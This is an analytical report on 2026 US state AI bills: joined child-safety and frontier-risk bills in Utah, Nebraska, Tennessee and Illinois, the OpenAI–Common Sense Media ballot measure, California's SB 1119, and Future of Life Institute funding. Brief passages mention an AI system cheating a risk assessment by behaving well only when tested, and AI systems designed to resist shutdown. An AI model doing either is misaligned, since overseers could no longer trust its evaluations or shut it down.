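It is hard to tell how much the memo mattered. The leaders may have adopted these objections in response to the White House, but the objections also matched Utah's existing approach. The leaders backed another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which required chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and prohibited them from encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. It also required consent before a company used a minor's data. HB 438 had passed the House and a Senate committee by the day Schultz spoke. Like the California laws, it regulated what a chatbot does in a conversation, and it did not require companies to publish assessments of their most powerful models.

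### The charge of using children as cover

After the session, The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* accused activists linked to effective altruism of using children to "smuggle AI regulation into red states". It alleged that the activists looked for Republicans sceptical of AI, presented regulation as child protection, commissioned polls and hired local Republicans to lobby. The Washington Examiner reported many of the same facts, but its complaint was about the groups' ties to progressive donors and Democratic staff. It did not accuse effective altruism of anything.

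The main facts about lobbying are accurate. Encode's donation came five days before the date on Fiefia's bill, and both groups worked for its passage. The timing shows that Encode was helping a legislator it wanted to see promoted, but not that it bought the bill, since nobody is likely to have conceived and drafted it in five days and Doris had registered as a lobbyist three months earlier. The two outlets disagree about which supporter of the bill commissioned the Utah poll. The Dossier attributes it to the Secure AI Project, while the Washington Examiner reports that Encode paid for it with the project's help.

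There is less evidence for the Dossier's claim that both groups are part of a network funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Moskovitz's foundation, but the project does not disclose its donors. The Washington Examiner cites 2024 tax documents showing that Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. Those grants don't support the claim about Moskovitz, though they don't rule out other funding.

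The Dossier also exaggerates how closely the bills resembled one another. It calls HB 286 a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. That fairly describes the definition of catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not require a child protection plan. Nebraska's bill also differed somewhat from Utah's, because it covered large chatbot companies whether or not they trained frontier models.

The most serious part of the accusation is that the groups concealed what they wanted. Legislators could hardly have missed their aims. The official summary of HB 286 first describes it as a bill about frontier models, and in Nebraska Doris talked openly about bioweapons. The groups were less open in their publicity. ARI's headline called HB 286 a "Kids AI Safety Bill", and its statement described the catastrophic-risk half only as "cyber security threats". The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has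 links to the Left* (2026) reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety from Washington and San Francisco. A voter who saw only that name, or only ARI's headline, would have had a poor idea of who was campaigning and why.

Both groups replied to the Washington Examiner. Adam Billen of Encode said the group was nonpartisan and had worked with "survivor parents on both sides of the aisle". He pointed out that it had supported Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on a law against sexual deepfakes. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, said the group was proud to help legislators of both parties protect "children and the public" from severe harm. The project later said many elected officials had approached it for help. These replies address the charge of partisanship better than the charge about children, because a group can work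 with both parties and still use a popular issue to promote a less popular one.

Fiefia did not respond to the Washington Examiner. DeSerio had already answered critics who thought parents should deal with AI themselves, telling Deseret News that nobody can "outsmart an algorithm" and that HB 286 would not replace parents, only require openness from companies that had put engagement before children's health. She had campaigned for AI regulation since 2022, long before Fiefia introduced his bill, so her campaign did not start with the groups, though they may have benefited from her support.

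### Nebraska's chatbot law

Nebraska's committee heard LB 1185, Senator Eliot Bostar's narrower bill on chatbots, on the same day as LB 1083. Google, a statewide technology association and the Greater Omaha Chamber testified for LB 1185. The two business groups liked that only the attorney general could enforce the bill and that it would not automatically make a model's developer liable for what another company did with the model. Nobody testified against either bill, and the committee took no immediate action, according to *AI safety regulations considered* in Unicameral Update, the legislature's news service.

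Governor Jim Pillen approved Bostar's proposal on April 14 as part of a larger bill, LB 525, which also protects farmers' data. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), chatbot operators must remind minors that they are talking to AI and have a protocol for conversations about suicide. They must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexual images for minors, sexually objectifying them, simulating emotional dependence on them or role-playing a romance between an adult and a child. They may not give minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, a rule California had dropped from SB 243. The chatbot rules take effect in July 2027.

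For a parent, these rules are more concrete than anything in LB 1083. A company could have complied with the joined bill by publishing a weak plan and following it, while LB 525 requires action against particular behaviour. But the narrow law left out most of what would let outsiders find a problem that legislators had not anticipated:

- Operators do not have to assess a chatbot's risks to children before adopting a new model, or publish the results.
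- They do not have to report deaths, injuries or other incidents to the attorney general.
- Employees who disclose a danger get no new protection.
- Developers of the most powerful models have no duties concerning catastrophic risk.

The law also exempts a chatbot built into another app, unless that app is itself a conversational AI service. Read literally, this could exempt an AI companion inside a social media app, which is one of the easiest places for a teenager to find one. Penalties cannot exceed $500,000 per operator, and families cannot sue under the law.

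LB 525 partly supports Anton Leicht's warning that companies would back narrow child safety laws instead of broader ones. Google supported the narrow bill and got a version of it. But nobody from the industry testified against LB 1083 either, so its supporters cannot simply blame a visible campaign by technology companies. The governor had asked for LB 525, which gave Bostar's proposal an advantage over Storer's.

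### Tennessee's bill loses its frontier half

Prominent Republicans Senator Ken Yager and Deputy Speaker Jason Zachary sponsored Tennessee's combined bill, SB 2171 in the Senate and HB 1898 in the House. As introduced, it used thresholds like Nebraska's, including a million monthly users for chatbots and $500 million in annual revenue for developers, according to the Memphis Flyer.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed the bill. In March, its *Testimony In Opposition to Tennessee SB 2171* (2026) called the bill's requirements vague and unworkable and argued that they conflicted with federal policy. In April, NetChoice added that the costs would fall hardest on start-ups and small businesses. But the bill's thresholds excluded nearly all such companies. NetChoice's objection that the bill might violate the First Amendment is more serious, because requiring a company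 to publish statements about its own risks compels speech, though governments require many kinds of safety disclosure.

In April, StateScoop reported that sponsors had significantly narrowed the bill after a White House review. The version it described required companies to publish plans for protecting children from physical harm and emotional distress. An automated summary of a legislative meeting, published on Citizen Portal, describes an amendment that limited the bill to child safety duties for chatbots with over a million users. According to the summary, the sponsor said the White House had suggested a narrower scope. The automated wording may be unreliable, but the summary agrees with StateScoop's account.

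If so, the administration's approach had changed since February, when it called Utah's bill unfixable. In Tennessee it apparently proposed to fix the bill by removing the part AI safety groups cared about most. A child-protection group could still have supported what remained. The amended bill still required plans, risk assessments and incident reports, which Nebraska's chatbot law did not, and it would have been an example of a child-protection law that went beyond warnings and crisis referrals.

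The bill failed even after the catastrophic-risk provisions were removed, so those provisions cannot have been its only problem. The House passed it on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24. Tennessee did enact a separate chatbot bill, SB 1700, which LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB1700* (2026) lists as passed on May 22.

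### Illinois keeps only the frontier half

Illinois instead enacted a law on frontier models alone. HB 4705 returned to the House Rules Committee on March 27, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, then became the House sponsor of the frontier-model bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6.

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains no child protection plan and no duties concerning minors or chatbots in its operative sections. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Each year, large frontier developers must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance, and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The law's own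 whistleblower protections cover employees who work on critical safety incidents, so they would seldom help someone who discovered that a chatbot was harming teenagers.

AI safety groups also made concessions. SB 315 does not contain HB 4705's ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risk. HB 4705 would also have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model, while SB 315 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. By then, people who intend to misuse the model could already have it.

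Illinois's yearly audit requirement was the first in the country, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade association TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Only five senators voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

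Wisor had helped to shape the bill for the Secure AI Project. He called it "a huge step forward" but said that an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a model could pass and still be dangerous. As a next step, he described having outsiders judge whether a model is ready for release. He did not mention restoring the child-protection half of the bill in the remarks that Dougherty quoted. This is a small sign of the group's priorities, but a brief interview about a law on frontier AI is not a fair test of its commitment to children.

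### Did the halves pass separately?

The four outcomes broadly fit the pattern that child protection and catastrophic risk passed separately or not at all.

| State | What happened to the joined bill | What advanced separately |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 got no floor vote before the session ended on March 6 | HB 438, on chatbots, passed the House and a Senate committee by March 2 |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 had a hearing on February 9 but did not become law | LB 525, including rules for chatbots, became law in April |
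| Tennessee | HB 1898 passed the House after losing its frontier provisions; the Senate version died in April | SB 1700, on chatbots, passed in May |
| Illinois | HB 4705 went back to the Rules Committee in March | SB 315, on frontier models, became law in July |

In the three Republican-controlled states, only the child protection bills made progress, while Democratic Illinois passed the frontier law. If AI safety groups were using children to get frontier regulation through Republican legislatures, they failed in all three. One reason, as Schultz's remark shows, is that he could separate the parts of HB 286 that protected children from the rest, and so could the White House. Adding child protection made a bill easier to introduce and gave it sympathetic witnesses, but opponents still objected to the frontier provisions.

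Company preferences and the lack of a precedent may also explain the outcomes, along with party control and pressure from the White House. Google supported the narrow bill in Nebraska, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the frontier law in Illinois. Large companies may find it easier to accept one familiar set of duties at a time. California's laws also gave legislators working models for child protection and catastrophic risk separately, but no state had yet enforced both together. Four bills in one year are too few to separate these causes, and most bills fail whatever they contain.

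Separate laws can still cover both kinds of risk. Illinois requires yearly audits of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and in September 2026 California required child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. A company such as OpenAI could soon have to satisfy both, with different auditors examining its models for different dangers. But that depends on laws in two different states, and a family in Nebraska or Utah has no power to make either state keep its law.

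## The OpenAI and Common Sense Media ballot measure

California's child safety audits came out of a dispute over who should write the rules for companion chatbots. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, proposed a ballot measure. Three months later it agreed to back a joint measure with OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the bill. Several of Common Sense Media's former allies, including Encode, opposed the joint measure, and the two partners halted it. Legislators then wrote their own law, which Encode, Common Sense Media and OpenAI all eventually supported.

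### From rivals to partners

In California, a campaign that collects enough voters' signatures can put a proposed law on the ballot. Common Sense Media filed the California Kids AI Safety Act soon after the veto. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes the initiative as going further than AB 1064. It would have prohibited certain chatbot behaviour outright, sorted children's AI products into four levels of risk, required safety audits and given injured minors a right to sue.

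OpenAI filed a rival initiative in December. It largely repeated SB 243, the chatbot law Newsom had already signed, so it would have changed little by itself. But each initiative included a clause under which whichever won more votes would cancel the other. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stronger proposal without persuading anyone to vote against it, by winning more votes for its similar-sounding one. CalMatters reported that critics called the move manipulative. Common Sense Media also had reason to fear an expensive campaign, since Uber, DoorDash and other gig-work companies had spent $200 million on a successful California initiative in 2020.

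On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media replaced their two ballot initiatives with one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder and chief executive, said in the announcement that competing measures would have confused voters (Common Sense Media, 2026).

To agree on a joint measure, OpenAI accepted independent audits, a ban on advertising aimed at children, and limits on chatbots that foster emotional dependence or simulate romance. Common Sense Media dropped its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also dropped the private right of action, which left enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

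The merged measure also required a two-thirds vote of the legislature for later amendments, as OpenAI had wanted. Ballotpedia (2025) reported that OpenAI's own initiative had the same requirement, while Steyer's original initiative allowed amendments by a simple majority. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected that the measure would put the rules into the state constitution and make them too hard to update. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) in fact amends an ordinary state code, but the two-thirds requirement would have made the rules almost as hard to update.

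Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate". KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* quotes Lehane and reports that OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over suicides and delusions at the time. Steyer said he would pursue any strategy that got protections into law, and told reporters that ideally the legislature would pass something similar quickly and "save us a lot of money".

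### How the measure compared with AB 1064

The merged measure was weaker than AB 1064 on harm and liability but stronger on audits. Eight groups criticised the measure section by section in a letter of February 4, published on the website of Common Cause (2026), and the table's account of the measure relies mainly on that letter. The groups included Mothers Against Media Addiction, Tech Oversight California, Children Now and the Children's Advocacy Institute.

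| | AB 1064 | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A list of harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm and sexual exchanges; nobody had to suffer an injury | "Severe harms", meaning significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence |
| Who could sue | The attorney general; a harmed child or the child's parent | The attorney general only |
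| Penalties | $25,000 per violation; actual and punitive damages for families | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful; no punitive damages |
| Audits | None in the final version | Yearly independent audits, with confidential reports to the attorney general |
| Age assurance | From 2027, protections for every user the company had not reasonably determined to be an adult | Companies could use their own system to estimate age |

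The merged measure differed most from AB 1064 in its definition of harm. Suppose a chatbot carried on a romance with a 14-year-old for months and left her withdrawn and distressed, but physically unhurt. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably have sexual exchanges with them, and her parents could have sued. The merged measure would also have required companies to prevent simulated romance, but her distress would not have counted as a severe harm, and her parents could not have sued under the measure. According to the eight groups, even the attorney general could have sought penalties only for procedural failures, not for the injury itself.

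The groups also read the measure as blocking class actions over harm to children from AI "under any provision of law", and as preventing anyone from using California's unfair-competition statute to challenge a violation. These limits would not obviously have stopped an individual product-liability suit like the one Adam Raine's parents had brought against OpenAI, but they would have made it harder for many families with smaller injuries to sue together.

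The groups objected that the measure would weaken AB 1043, a 2025 law under which phones and computers will send apps each user's age bracket. A company that receives this signal is legally considered to know the user's age range. If the company could rely on its own estimate instead, a family might find it harder to prove that the company knew the user was a child.

Two of the groups' other complaints are less convincing. They argued that a privacy rule limited to businesses would probably exempt OpenAI because it was a nonprofit, but California and Delaware had by then agreed to let it restructure as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit business. They also feared that an exemption for systems that businesses use "solely" for commercial purposes might cover ChatGPT, even though millions of people use it at home.

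The audits were a real gain, because legislators had dropped them from all three of California's main AI bills in 2025 and Common Sense Media had now got OpenAI, which would itself be audited, to agree to them. The eight groups objected that the public would never see the reports, and that the attorney general could publish common findings but not name the companies responsible.

### Former allies object

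John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and signed the February letter. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports his complaint that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had lobbied alongside Common Sense Media. Bennett was also puzzled by the tactics, because campaigners usually start with a very strong initiative and bargain down from it in the legislature. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the two-thirds rule so that a weak law would be hard to strengthen.

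Common Sense Media did not answer the February letter's specific objections, but said the measure would be the "strongest, most comprehensive youth AI safety law in the country", whether voters or legislators passed it. That claim was easier to defend when comparing the measure with existing laws than with AB 1064, the bill Common Sense Media had sponsored the year before.

By February 12 OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the initiative. Encode and the child-protection group Fairplay welcomed the decision in a joint statement (Fairplay, 2026). They wrote that "we cannot have industry writing its own rules", and said that a broad coalition of organisations and parents had been ready to oppose the initiative and would oppose any legislation OpenAI proposed that mirrored it.

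However, OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the measure, and on March 18 more than two dozen groups, including Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked it to do so. According to EPIC (2026), the signatories noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. By OpenAI's count, suicidal thoughts came up in the conversations of more than a million ChatGPT users a week. The groups told OpenAI that a company "with this record" should not be writing the rules.

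The million-user figure measures how many people in distress turn to ChatGPT, not how many it harms. The argument about authorship does not depend on that figure. A company that helps write a law knows which duties it can already meet and which would cost it the most. EPIC made a related point about precedent. Lehane had said in January that he hoped the measure would become a model for other states.

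Common Sense Media defended the whole measure in its public reply to the groups in February, but did not defend it for much longer. On March 26, eight days after the second letter, Steyer welcomed new bills by Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). The measure was still on hold at the end of June, after the deadline for the November ballot had passed.

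The dispute divided child-protection groups from one another. Encode, an AI safety group, sided with Fairplay, Mothers Against Media Addiction and privacy campaigners, while Common Sense Media, the best-known child-protection group, sided with OpenAI. Only months earlier, Fairplay, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Encode had all supported AB 1064 alongside Common Sense Media. They now disagreed with Common Sense Media about whether to accept weaker rules that OpenAI would help to pass or hold out for stronger ones that OpenAI might help to defeat.

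### Undisclosed funding and the 2025 subpoenas

After the ballot campaign stopped, a new organisation funded entirely by OpenAI, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, took up its proposals in the legislature. In March the coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse its policy priorities without telling them who funded it. The encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* adds that some of these groups had received earlier emails about the ballot measure, the first of which also did not mention OpenAI's involvement.

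The request was unlikely to persuade the campaign's known opponents. Fairplay and Encode had already promised to fight any bill modelled on the initiative, and the March letter appeared in the same month as the coalition's approach. But a smaller group that had not followed the dispute might have seen a list of reasonable protections from what looked like a parents' organisation and unknowingly lent its name to OpenAI's lobbying.

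Encode had its own reasons to distrust OpenAI. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators and others. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk was backing its critics. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

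This history makes Encode's motives for opposing the measure harder to judge. Its opposition risked its relationship with Common Sense Media, which had helped it pass SB 53, and so looks like loyalty to the other child-protection groups. But Encode was also resisting OpenAI, which had demanded its private documents, and it might have done so even if it cared little about chatbots.

### SB 1119 and AB 2023

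Padilla introduced SB 1119 in the Senate, and Wicks and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2023 in the Assembly. The two bills were identical in April. According to a July analysis by the California Legislature, they built on the ballot measure's framework. They shared many of its provisions, including age assurance, risk assessments, parental controls and confidential audits. But they also covered severe psychological harm, gave families a right to sue, and left every remedy in other laws intact. As ordinary statutes, they could also be amended by a simple majority.

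The June 25 version of the bill would have required companies to limit a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changed the settings, and to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies. It defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and as excessively so if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decisions or choices. Start-ups called this too vague to follow, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. TechNet complained that the bill brought back the audits that legislators had removed from SB 243 the year before.

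The positions of the main organisations shifted as the bill changed.

| | Ballot measure, January to March | SB 1119 in April | SB 1119 in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Wrote and sponsored it | Had welcomed the bill but was not a listed supporter | Supported it |
| Encode | Opposed it | Supported it | Supported it but wanted it stronger |
| Children's Advocacy Institute | Criticised it | Opposed it | Would support it if amended |
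| OpenAI | Sponsored it | Not listed | Not listed; endorsed it in late August |

The Children's Advocacy Institute stayed opposed the longest. An April analysis by the California Legislature quotes its view that no law adequately protects children if it lets companies manipulate them emotionally to keep them coming back. The institute also objected to covering only severe emotional harm, and warned that an AI system might cheat on a risk assessment. AI safety researchers share that last worry, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would invalidate their own evaluations too. By July the institute had moved from opposition to conditional support, asking legislators to borrow from a New York bill that built on AB 1064.

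Encode supported SB 1119 while the institute still opposed it, so Encode was not simply following the strictest child-protection group. The bill drew on an initiative that Encode had promised to fight in any new form, but Encode may have accepted it because elected legislators had written the new text in public and restored the right to sue. Supporting the bill also meant backing Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, whose committees and votes Encode might need again.

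In April, legislative staff suggested amending the bill to let companies apply the protections to everyone instead of checking ages, and the final law includes that option. The industry coalition objected to sharing audit reports with private advocacy groups, and by July the bill gave access only to government agencies, prosecutors and researchers. On August 28, three days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue.

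The Assembly had passed AB 2023 on May 27, but the legislators behind both bills put their names to SB 1119 and sent that one to the governor. It passed the Assembly 64 to 4 and the Senate 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 10. Legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents described the law as "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

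### What the final law requires

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. When a 14-year-old opens a chatbot app on a phone, the company can usually determine her age from the phone's signal. If she uses a web browser, there may be no signal, and the company will need another method. The attorney general's draft rules allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic checks that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but they do not accept a user's own statement of age.

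A company can avoid checking anyone's identity only if it gives adults a chatbot designed for children. This option partly eases the privacy conflict that age assurance creates, but few companies with paying adult users are likely to choose it. A company that excludes children must still check ages, though it avoids most of the other duties.

Companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also publish a child safety policy, turn off long-term memory by default and undergo independent audits. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. According to the bill authors' summary, the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, including romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that fosters reliance on the chatbot. This provision moved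 the bill closer to what the Children's Advocacy Institute had asked for and kept a version of AB 1064's rule on sycophancy.

Some protections became weaker. The July version of the bill would have required a company to notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. As Eichen and Leong read the final law, when a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, a company can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies must alert parents. If the two lawyers are right, that overstates the duty, because a company could comply without telling a parent.

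Families can sue over harmful outputs and over failures in crisis referrals, parental notices and default settings. That list does not include missing risk assessments or audits, so public prosecutors will probably have to enforce those duties. These are also the duties closest to what AI safety groups want. SB 1119 does not address catastrophic risk, but it requires the kind of pre-release testing and outside checks that those groups have sought for the most powerful models.

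### A company borrows the cause

OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 in a letter dated August 28, the day legislators narrowed the right to sue. In the letter, OpenAI (2026) praised the age checks, audits and parental tools, and described the bill as building on the company's own work, including the ballot measure, but did not mention families' right to sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor the week before the vote. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week, and nobody has shown that OpenAI obtained the amendment. The timing suggests that the company preferred to see the bill's final text before endorsing it.

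OpenAI also had a practical interest in how the bill treated chatbot memory. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argued for letting teenagers use ChatGPT's memory, partly because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can recognise a worrying pattern. Common Sense Media's own tests partly support this, since they found that chatbots missed signs of a crisis scattered through a conversation. But memory also allows a chatbot to sustain a relationship with a lonely teenager and makes the product harder to leave.

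OpenAI's first initiative is the best evidence that the company was issue-borrowing, or taking up child safety mainly because it helped the company. The initiative's text offered children almost nothing new and could have cancelled a much stronger one. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the AI ethics critics' main organisations, thinks public fear of AI has made it impossible for technology companies to oppose every rule. In AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she says their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". Lehane's remark about a licence to operate describes the same strategy in friendlier terms.

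The later evidence is more mixed. OpenAI accepted outside audits in January and launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, before any law required it. It then backed a law that lets families sue it. But the Senate had already passed the bill with no votes against it, so opposing it would probably have achieved little and looked bad. OpenAI could also have used child safety for its own ends and still made children safer. The ballot measure gave legislators a framework that a leading developer had publicly accepted, which made it harder for the industry to call audits unworkable. It is impossible to know how much this helped, because Newsom had promised a new chatbot bill when he vetoed AB 1064.

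AI safety groups face similar suspicion when they campaign on children's behalf, and they have used some similar methods. Encode and the Secure AI Project, for example, campaigned under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety. Unlike these groups, OpenAI sells the product that the rules would govern, and any limit on liability it secures could save it money in court. A parents' group asked to endorse such rules needs to know about this financial interest before it agrees.

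## Funding, declarations and shared organisations

AI safety donors don't sell chatbots, so a parents' group that takes their money has a smaller conflict of interest than one that takes OpenAI's. But these donors still want something from their partners. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2023 pause letter, has paid for projects by conservative family researchers, youth campaigners and parents. It also convened the meeting that led to the most ambitious joint text so far. Its money may have helped existing allies do more of what they already wanted to do, or it may have made separate groups look as if they had reached the same view independently.

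### Grants to family and youth groups

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, whose poll produced the much-quoted figure of 90% support for protecting children. FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) describes the grant as support for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project to guide AI development in the interests of families. It also describes the think tank's research as attracting respect "from across the ideological spectrum", which helps explain why an AI safety group would want it as a partner. FLI's *2025 Grants* also lists awards to Organized Intelligence, a religious initiative in Utah, and to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, for work on AI and its risks.

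FLI also held an open competition that year, with up to $5 million for projects that would engage the public or particular groups in AI safety. It expected to give most projects between $100,000 and $500,000. One award supported "Building Parent Power for AI Safety". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, this project investigates concerns about children's use of AI, develops safety resources and pushes legislators and companies to act. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 award from the same competition to a group that wants nobody to build powerful AI until people know how to keep it safe.

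*Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a page for grant-seekers from Granted, lists two other winners. The Young People's Alliance Education Fund received support for a "bipartisan youth-led AI framework" and for building a coalition. The Economic Security Project, whose California arm co-sponsored SB 1047, received support for policy campaigns in Sacramento.

FLI's rules favoured applicants who shared its outlook. It referred them to its published position on AI, and it was unlikely to fund projects that were "dismissive of the enormous implications and risks" of powerful AI. It paid multi-year grants one year at a time, depending on progress, so a group hoping for its next payment had some reason not to quarrel with FLI in public. But FLI preferred funding specific projects to giving general support, so recipients were less likely to depend on it for their whole budget.

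The dates suggest that these grants did not create the alliance. FLI planned to announce the competition's results in June 2025. By then the Young People's Alliance had joined Encode in the complaint about Replika and in the brief supporting Megan Garcia's case, and SB 1047 had been vetoed. The order is less clear for the Institute for Family Studies. It signed the letter against the federal moratorium alongside FLI on June 30, 2025, but FLI gives only the year of the institute's grant.

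Money from other AI safety donors is harder to trace. The Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a republished New York Times article, reports that Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar have funded some of the established groups that newcomers to AI activism encounter. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, became worried when an AI companion nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. He later met the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that receives donations from people with ties to effective altruism, and held a discussion with its leader at his church. The nonprofit helped him become a campaigner, and he has since spoken at other churches and helped draft materials for religious leaders.

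Some AI safety money is also secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, a political group concerned with AI risk, for using a type of nonprofit that can hide its donors. Its main opponent, the industry-backed Leading the Future, discloses all its donors. FLI publishes its grants, but a legislator who saw FLI and the Institute for Family Studies on a list of signatories would not learn from it that FLI had funded the institute.

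### The Protect What's Human campaign

FLI has budgeted far more for its own advertising than for any of these grants. It launched a campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, puts the budget at up to $8 million and names Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states.

In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs describes two one-minute advertisements. In one, viewers are asked whether the next generation will grow up with friends, teachers and first dates, and told that machines cannot raise children. The other is a tribute to the hands that built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. Garcia endorsed the campaign. By Combs's account, neither advertisement mentions superintelligence, although FLI had organised a petition to prohibit its development a few months earlier.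 This approach is close to Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to start with everyday concerns.

Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder and chair, told Canadian members of parliament that he would start with child safety because it was "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said that once governments required AI companies to show independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, they could add other safety standards. TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* attributes the same reasoning to him.

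Tegmark chose child safety because it can win, which is a form of issue-borrowing, but he did not hide this from his partners. His first step would also help parents even if legislators never took the next one. FLI has also done some work on companion chatbots that does little for its main cause. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. This work was aimed at dangerous companion apps.

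### Three joint texts

Between May 2025 and March 2026, coalitions published three joint texts about AI that dealt with children. The comparison below draws on Lucas's *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids* (2025), Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

| | National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety, May 2025 | Chatbot recommendations, November 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
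|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Representatives of more than 50 organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, the Ethics and Public Policy Center and Issue One | Youth, family and consumer groups, including Common Sense Media, Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and Public Citizen | Hundreds of organisations, including FLI, Encode, PauseAI, the Institute for Family Studies, Heat Initiative and the American Federation of Teachers |
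| Children | No manipulative design, including humanlike companions; parental controls; limits on data; outside audits and testing before release | Humanlike chatbots for adults only; age verification; a private right of action | No exploiting of children through emotional attachment; tests of chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Not covered | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; off-switches; no systems designed to resist shutdown |

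The May 2025 declaration already included demands for audits and testing before release, which AI safety groups also wanted. Its signatories published it a month before FLI was due to choose its competition winners, and none of the signatories Lucas names came from an AI safety group. Child-protection groups therefore didn't need FLI's grants to arrive at these demands.

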